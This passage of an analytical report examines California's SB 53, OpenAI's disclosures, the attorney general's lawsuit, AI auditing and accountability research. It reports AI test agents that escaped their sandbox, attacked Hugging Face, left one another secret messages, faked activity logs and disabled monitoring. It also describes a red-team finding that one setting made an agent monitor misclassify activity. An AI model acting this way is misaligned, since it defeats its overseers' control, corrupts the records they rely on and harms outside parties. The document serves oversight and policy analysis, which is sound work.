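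The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

The group could make its accusation without a leak, by comparing the published framework with what OpenAI had disclosed about the release. But whether OpenAI had broken the framework depended partly on an ability that the company itself could not measure well, so the published documents could not settle the dispute.

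### Risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirement. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model receives a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier calls for particular mitigations. The EU Code specifies the same four risks for every model, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with both the Code and SB 53 in mind.

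OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier or had a section for any of the four categories. In an analysis made public on 14 September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year.

This allegation is much easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can search a system card for a tier without having to decide what "long-range autonomy" means.

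OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. It had assessed both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

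This is a fairly good answer for cyber risk. Readers learn at least as much from being told that Astra is at the top of OpenAI's older scale as they would from "tier three" alone, and a court might treat the missing tier as a technicality. But the company would still have to show that it applied the mitigations for the right tier, which is harder if it never assigned one.

This answer fails for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk and so cannot substitute for the missing tier. OpenAI had been warning publicly about AI systems slipping out of human control, and its own agents had done so two months earlier. Readers could not find the loss-of-control rating that OpenAI had promised to assign to Astra.

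OpenAI might have assigned the tiers and kept them private, perhaps sending them to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. That would answer the charge that it ignored its own framework, but a loss-of-control rating for Astra arguably belonged in the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires at release. OpenAI could reply that a summary need not include every result, but it would be hard to argue that this rating was a minor one.

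Forlini found it unclear why OpenAI had published the framework but no tiers. Different teams may have written the two kinds of document. If legal and policy staff drafted the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy regulators while safety staff kept using the Preparedness Framework, the company could have been in breach even though each group did its job properly. A company with one framework is less likely to make this mistake.

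OpenAI can now fix the problem in two ways. It can assign the tiers, which for loss of control means rating a danger that the whole industry measures poorly. Or it can delete the tiers from the framework and publish a justification within 30 days, after which the commitment would no longer apply to later models. The second option would take less work, and SB 53 allows it. The deletion would at least be easy to notice, because people now know from The Midas Project's accusation which commitment to look for.

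### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. They were apparently trying to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

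The second reason is more doubtful than the first. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls is the one category of incident that requires no injury, and the exclusion covers such deception only in tests designed to draw it out. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, which cites an independent report from METR, the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

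A lawyer could therefore argue that the agents deceived OpenAI when it wasn't testing them for deception. The state would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could answer that nobody came close to dying. Snow may not have considered the argument, because he spoke about two weeks before the independent report appeared.

The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible for ordinary breaches, such as a stolen employee password, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out an attack by the company's own models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

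Because the disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could set its terms. It let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. Their report details what the agents did but doesn't show what OpenAI's managers knew in May and why testing continued. Calvin called that an open question. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. The company has since called for a stronger SB 53.

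A duty to justify internal testing would have been useful because it would have applied before the attack. SB 53's rules on internal use did not require OpenAI to explain why it considered a particular test safe to run. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. That can be a good reason, but an adequate explanation would also have covered what would contain the models without the filters and what warning sign would make the company stop.

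### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

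The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta uses it to argue that uncontrolled testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

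SB 53 does not appear in the caption or in the introduction, where Bonta sets out his main accusations. It could still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. But the introduction mostly alleges deception and danger, which the state can try to prove without SB 53.

The older Unfair Competition Law has several advantages for him. A promise that a test environment is secure may not concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and SB 53 exempts honest, reasonable statements. Under the older law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A court can also order the company to change its practices, which would matter more to OpenAI than a fine.

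The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can also count each misleading document that reached the public as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

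### OpenAI's own statements as evidence

Bonta treats OpenAI's published reassurances as deceptive. The company told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, but he alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The introduction does not identify the policies. If they include the Frontier Governance Framework, the same facts might also support a claim under SB 53's duty to comply. If they are unpublished rules for running tests, SB 53 probably would not cover them, however serious the breach.

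Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also cites the company's more recent disclosures. In early October OpenAI revealed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

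SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish research of this kind, and other developers would benefit from reading it. Their lawyers will also notice that it appeared in a complaint within weeks. There is a real risk that this will discourage candor, though a company can reduce it by making its reassurances as careful as its warnings. If OpenAI had told the public that its test environments might not contain its strongest models, Bonta would have a weaker claim of deception but a stronger claim that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI would therefore have needed a good reason for running the tests anyway.

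### The incidents that OpenAI did not describe

OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its agents had been front-page news over the summer, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this part of the suit as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

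The number of incidents alone is a poor measure of the danger. "Lost control" might cover both an agent that opened one forbidden web page and one that broke into a government database, and a company that watches its agents closely will count more incidents than one that doesn't. Investigators would need to know when each incident happened, what the agent accessed, how long the company took to notice and what changed afterward. OpenAI may have good reasons to redact some of this from the public, since an account of how an agent escaped could help attackers, but those reasons are weaker for an investigator who can keep it confidential.

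SB 53 did little to get these details to the state because it does not require reports on incidents below its threshold. Bonta had to rely on subpoenas, which any business under investigation might receive. He served one on 30 September, and the lawsuit followed 47 days later.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI objects that Bonta seems to have singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that, since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. In August, OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning, according to Colin Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging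 Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

There is evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. The advocacy groups had earlier sued five developers under the same law, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in that suit alleges that several of the developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of loss-of-control events. This helps OpenAI answer the charge that its culture was unusually reckless, but not the charge that its public assurances were misleading, because a company describing its safeguards should mention a problem known across the industry.

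The improvements show that OpenAI took the attack seriously, and a judge might order fewer changes because of them. But they have a similar weakness as a defense, because Bonta can ask why the company did not isolate its test environments this well before July. OpenAI would have a good answer if it could produce a record from the spring showing that it had considered stronger isolation and had a sound reason to think the existing controls were enough.

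The two sides may also disagree about the harm. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers.

### A safety standard from older law

At his press conference, Bonta said the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). SB 53 contains no such rule and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

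Under public nuisance law, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's testing interfered substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights. This standard resembles the "unreasonable risk" standard in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, but a judge would apply it after the harm and without the technical protocols and audits the bill would have required.

OpenAI could object that the legislature considered such a standard and chose to require disclosure instead. California courts don't let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted. But the state supreme court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it, and SB 53 does not expressly permit unsafe testing.

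The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, partly because the companies had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected similar claims against opioid manufacturers. Those cases concerned products companies had sold to the public over many years, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

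If Bonta wins on nuisance, following a framework will not be a complete defense for developers in California. A court could find a company's testing unreasonably dangerous even if the company had published every required document and kept every promise in them. The company would then need records showing that it had understood the risk and had good grounds for accepting it, although SB 53 did not require it to record those grounds.

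## Auditors and whistleblowers as checks on the record

The Midas Project built its case against OpenAI from documents that OpenAI had published, so it could not find out what the company's managers knew or what its test logs contained. An auditor with access to the company can investigate both, and an employee may already know.

### What access adds

In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, in which an independent evaluator gets roughly an employee's access. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify what agents were doing, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw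 "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Even honest reports from Anthropic could not have revealed the flaw, because the company did not know about it.

Access also helps auditors find things the company knows but has not disclosed. Suppose the hypothetical developer whose model solved 52% of 200 hacking tasks had run the full set three times, scored 52%, 57% and 61%, and reported only the first run. The published figure would be accurate, and readers would have no reason to doubt it. An auditor who checked the logs would see all three runs and could ask the testers why the company chose the lowest score.

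Staff may volunteer things too. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell onsite evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management.

### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose the company's framework requires it to compare the raw score with a threshold of 60%, and the model scored 52% on its only run. An auditor checking compliance would pass the release. An auditor reading the same logs to assess whether the framework is adequate would ask why it doesn't account for the 6 and 14 points that outside users added to the scores of the last two models, and might conclude that the company should treat the threshold as crossed.

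A compliance audit is easier to carry out and defend because it measures the company against its own text. But weaknesses in that text also weaken the audit, and the prospect of an audit gives the company another reason to write vaguely.

To assess whether a developer's safety decisions are adequate, an auditor needs a standard from outside the developer's record. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify a developer's claims and also evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They acknowledge that this requires a meaningful set of safety standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

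An auditor could also examine a company's reasons without replacing them with its own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic for a federal rule of this kind. An independent evaluator would read a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review covering the rigor of the analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. The developer could still release the model over the evaluator's objection, but the public would know about it.

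### From logs to findings

An auditor starts with the unredacted framework and reports, the test logs, records of who approved what, and interviews with staff. The auditor then turns each promise into something to check. Suppose the framework requires a security engineer to approve every new permission for an internal agent, and the company granted 400 permissions last year. The auditor draws 60 at random and looks for the approvals. If 20 of the 400 lacked one, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the company picks the 60, the sample proves almost nothing, because the company could leave out the permissions that lacked approval.

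Random sampling covers only what the company recorded. METR's finding at Anthropic concerned activity that the system had mislabeled, and a sample of correctly labeled activity would have missed it. So the auditor also has to test the log, for instance by having a test agent take 50 forbidden actions and counting how many appear in it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluations produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Serious problems that a developer leaves unresolved would go to its board.

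For now, a clean audit means only that the auditors found no serious problem in what they saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. The first matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

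### Payment, access and checklists

The Federation of American Scientists objects, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), that AI safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies select. An audit firm with four clients that each pay $5 million a year would lose a quarter of its revenue if a harsh report drove one of them away. If the developers instead paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors, the firm would lose nothing by writing the harsh report, though the developers might then lobby the public body. Anthropic's proposal mentions pooled funding, and Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

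Charnock and colleagues list exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, among the ways to ease developers' worries about reputation. These clauses deserve particular suspicion because a developer could go through three evaluators and allow only the most favorable report to be published.

Limited access was the main weakness of the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research worked onsite for six days, but they could not query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts when the investigators asked.

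An audit can also fail while looking complete. A firm with many accountants and few AI researchers could confirm that a framework covers all ten subjects, that someone signed each assessment and that every document came out on time, without opening a log. This is the cheapest way to audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Annual audits would also lag behind releases. At Anthropic's recent pace of a new model every seven weeks, each audit would cover about seven models, most of them already out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire as soon as their assumptions no longer hold.

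Evaluators are also scarce, and not everyone trusts them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Even an evaluator who is financially independent of a company can have a reputation for caring too much or too little about catastrophe.

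### Outside checks in the law

The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audit requirement in September.

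The same July draft would also have helped outsiders by requiring developers to report how long evaluators had access to a model before release and what limits the company had put on their work or on what they could disclose. Developers would also have had to publish their reasoning for any release that would pose a catastrophic risk. The final act requires a large developer to state only the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

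| Law | What outsiders check | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Every year from 2030 | Attorney General |
| SB 53 as enacted | Nothing required | | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Every year | Attorney General and the state's emergency agency, with a public summary |
| EU Code | The model's capabilities and safeguards | With the model's risk assessment, unless an exception applies | AI Office |

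Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. They must describe any material deviation from the act and the rationale for it, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the result. A company would therefore have to give an outsider its reasons for breaking its framework, but not for following a weak one. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist yet for frontier AI.

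Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to an earlier one or the signatory searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. These evaluators might discover that the invented company's model scores 66%, not 52%. They would not normally find out that a manager had ignored the security team, because the appendix covers testing the model, not inspecting the company.

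### California's registry and its verification organizations

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may check AI systems. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state recognizes outside bodies, called independent verification organizations, as able to assess AI models for safety. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says these organizations must have the right expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must open by January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law.

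Newsom's September executive order sped up the criteria for verification organizations and the registry. According to the State of California, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry by 1 December 2027.

Both laws set rules for auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. In a letter opposing AB 1405, trade groups had called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said that it lacked comprehensive standards and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. A June draft of SB 813 separated two kinds of audit, with minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to show they did substantially better. The draft gave this work to a seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine,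 finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields AI affects. The final law put the Government Operations Agency in charge.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create California rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

### OpenAI's request and the November recommendations

OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and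 expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without accessing anyone else's computers.

These changes would have left the checking to OpenAI. A journalist at Business Insider suggested that the company also gained from the publicity, since it could advertise how capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for restraint. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's conduct over the original bill, still welcomed the request. The idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers, and he thought it was useful for them to hear it from OpenAI.

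The state went much further in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The Government Operations Agency wrote the document with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

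| Decision | Who decides under SB 53 | Who would decide under the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level of safety | Developer | State |
| Whether outsiders check | Developer | State, which would require it |
| Who selects and pays the checkers | Developer | Open question for the legislature |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer | Developer or state |
| How far AI may design its successor | Developer | Developer, within any state cap |
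| Safeguards above the minimum | Developer | Developer |

Whether the rest works could depend on the third row. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), praised the recommendations and noted that they leave this question to the legislature, which he found encouraging. However, the legislature might let developers choose, as they do now.

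Supporters argue that a company with a launch date should not judge its own safety, and that common rules protect careful companies from being undercut. If only some developers submit to audits, they pay for them while their rivals make similar claims for less. Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to put standards and independent verification into law, saying that trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises". AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage that promotes frontier AI auditing, wants the legislature to act even sooner, in a special session.

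The best argument against state standards is that the science may not support them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or do more to protect companies than people. A company that causes a disaster will use its certification as a defense in front of a jury. Companies may also do no more than the minimum standard requires, because a manager who wants to launch can point out that the model has already passed.

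California could avoid some of this by setting rules for decisions where it can't set pass marks. For example, it could require every developer to treat an inconclusive biology trial as a crossed threshold until a larger one shows otherwise. Developers could no longer give themselves the benefit of the doubt, but they would still design the trial and choose the safeguards. The drawback is that some harmless models would wait months for a larger trial.

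### Whom SB 53 protects

An employee may know about a bad decision long before an auditor arrives. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from preventing a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures, or punishing one for making them. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it includes safety team members but probably not salespeople or most product engineers.

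SB 53 protects an employee's disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The disclosure must go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee proves in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

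The July 2025 draft covered contractors as well as employees. It also protected outside organizations that helped a developer assess catastrophic risk, so a testing firm could have reported concerns to the attorney general regardless of its contract. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that contractors were removed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards.

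Business groups thought the protections went too far even after the amendments. They argued that California already protects employees who report illegal conduct, and that "danger" is too subjective a test in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. The existing protection covers employees who report breaches of SB 53, but not those who report the many dangerous decisions that SB 53 permits.

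| Who goes to the attorney general | About a breach of SB 53 | About a dangerous but lawful decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Protected | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Other employee | Protected by California's general whistleblower law | Probably not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

The list of recipients also omits outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to confide in visiting evaluators from METR, but those disclosures are not clearly protected. If California requires embedded evaluators, it should add them to the list. The EU protects more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also covers contractors and suppliers.

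### Written reasons and real ones

Suppose the invented company's file contains a memo dated 20 May. It explains that the 60% threshold already includes a margin, so the score of 52% needs no allowance and the company can release the model without identity checks. An auditor might well accept this respectable argument. But a member of the safety team remembers a draft from 2 April that added a 10-point allowance to the score and called for the checks. She also has a message from 14 April in which the head of product said the checks would delay the June launch and asked the team to find a way to stay under 60.

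The draft and the message show that the company looked for an argument after it chose the answer, though they do not prove that the threshold lacks a margin. If the company told the AI Office that its decision followed from the margin, the Office now has grounds to doubt the whole Model Report. In California, the message would badly weaken a good-faith defense if the company had made a misleading statement about the score. But if its framework required no allowance and it published only the score, it may not have broken SB 53. The safety employee could still take the matter to the attorney general if she reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial. An engineer on the product team who had received the same message would be taking a bigger risk by reporting it.

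Her most useful contribution might be the two dates. An attorney general can subpoena documents, but a company can answer a broad demand with blog posts and redacted emails, as Bonta says OpenAI did. That is much harder when the subpoena specifies a draft dated 2 April.

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts may be accurate, since testers can complete every required test in a week and still have no real chance of stopping the launch. A system card would not have mentioned the party, and SB 53 would not protect an employee who told a newspaper about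 it today.

Insiders can be mistaken. They see only part of a decision, they may have been wrong in an argument they lost, and a blunt message can look worse than it was. The head of product might have been sincerely asking whether the team had counted the margin twice. An investigator would have to interview both people and read the rest of the thread.

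## Experiments on whether having to give reasons improves decisions

For about four decades, psychologists have tested whether people decide better when they expect to have to explain their decisions. They call this expectation accountability. It can make people more self-critical, as a legislature might hope, or it can lead them to defend a choice they have already made, as the writer of the invented company's May memo did.

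*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and identified conditions that favor self-critical thinking. People have to know, before they make up their minds, that they will need to explain themselves. They also have to expect a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their conclusion, and whose views they don't know. Agreeing with an audience takes less effort than examining the question, but people can't do that when they don't know its views, so they have to prepare for objections from several directions.

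Few real demands for reasons meet all these conditions, and Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not help. Timing alone can determine whether accountability helps. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people read evidence from a murder trial and judged the defendant. They gave too much weight to whatever they read first if they never expected to explain their judgment, or if they learned that they would have to only after reading the evidence. People who knew before reading avoided this mistake.

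### Self-criticism before a choice and defense after it

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, produced both reactions in one experiment. They asked 325 people for their positions on four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some people wrote down their private thoughts before taking a position, and others did so afterward. Most expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, and the rest expected complete anonymity. The researchers described the other participant as liberal to some of those expecting a conversation and as conservative to others, and gave the remainder no description.

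Scorers then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. An answer that simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while one that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
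| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position thought in the most complex way when they expected to discuss the issue with someone whose views they didn't know. Those who had already taken a position thought more simply when they expected the same conversation than people who expected none, and they mostly looked for reasons why they were right.

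When people knew their audience's views, they shifted their stated positions toward them, at least if they wrote down their thoughts first. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average position was about 4.8 for people who were anonymous, 5.5 for those who expected a liberal audience and 4.4 for those who expected a conservative one.

All the participants who expected a conversation knew about it from the start, so early warning did not prevent defensive writing. A company that signs the EU Code also knows months ahead that it will owe the AI Office a Model Report. This experiment suggests that its staff will write a one-sided case if they set out the reasons after executives have committed to a launch.

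The experiment measured complexity, not accuracy, and none of the four issues has a correct answer. A safety team could write a subtle account of both sides and still misjudge the risk. Even the group with the highest average complexity score reached only 2.05 out of 7.

Experiments closer to business decisions also found defensiveness and conformity. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which people decided whether to keep funding a failing policy. They were most likely to put in more money if their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

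The evidence that accountability can either help or harm decisions is fairly firm. Hall (2015) reviews a wide range of studies and reports that accountability both reduces and amplifies cognitive biases. The full list of conditions that determine its effect is less certain, because individual experiments usually vary only one or two of them.

### Judging the process or the outcome

The AI laws mostly hold companies accountable for process, meaning how they assess and manage risk. Outcome accountability would depend on whether their predictions came true or their models caused harm.

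Laboratory studies have tended to favor holding people accountable for how they make decisions rather than for the results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into failing projects and better at judging how confident they should be. People who answer only for results may become anxious about things they can't control, and nobody has told them how to do better.

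But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organizations. In most of the experiments, people didn't know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to find one that they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure even if it's poor, and point to it if things go wrong.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test with 1,850 forecasters. From August 2014 to June 2015, these people could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them received the same training. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three systems:

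- **Outcome:** the researchers scored only the accuracy of the forecasts.
- **Process:** they scored how diligently people worked and how useful other forecasters found their written explanations.
- **Hybrid:** accuracy and process each counted for half.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each stated probability and what happened, then adds the squares. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, because the 25% given to it not happening also counts. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

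When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On yes-or-no questions, the outcome group's lead over the process group is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 63% chance and giving it 59%. The lead grew over the ten months. It was smaller for individual forecasters, and disappeared on one of two measures of accuracy.

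A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.411. That comparison is weaker because the group had no training and the researchers did not randomly assign its members from the same pool.

The process group explained its forecasts better. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one of its explanations, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group, and these changes usually made the readers more accurate. A duty to give reasons might likewise help regulators and other developers learn from a company's decisions, even if it doesn't improve those decisions. But the most persuasive explanations came from the group with the worst forecasts, so a regulator shouldn't treat a convincing report as proof of good judgment.

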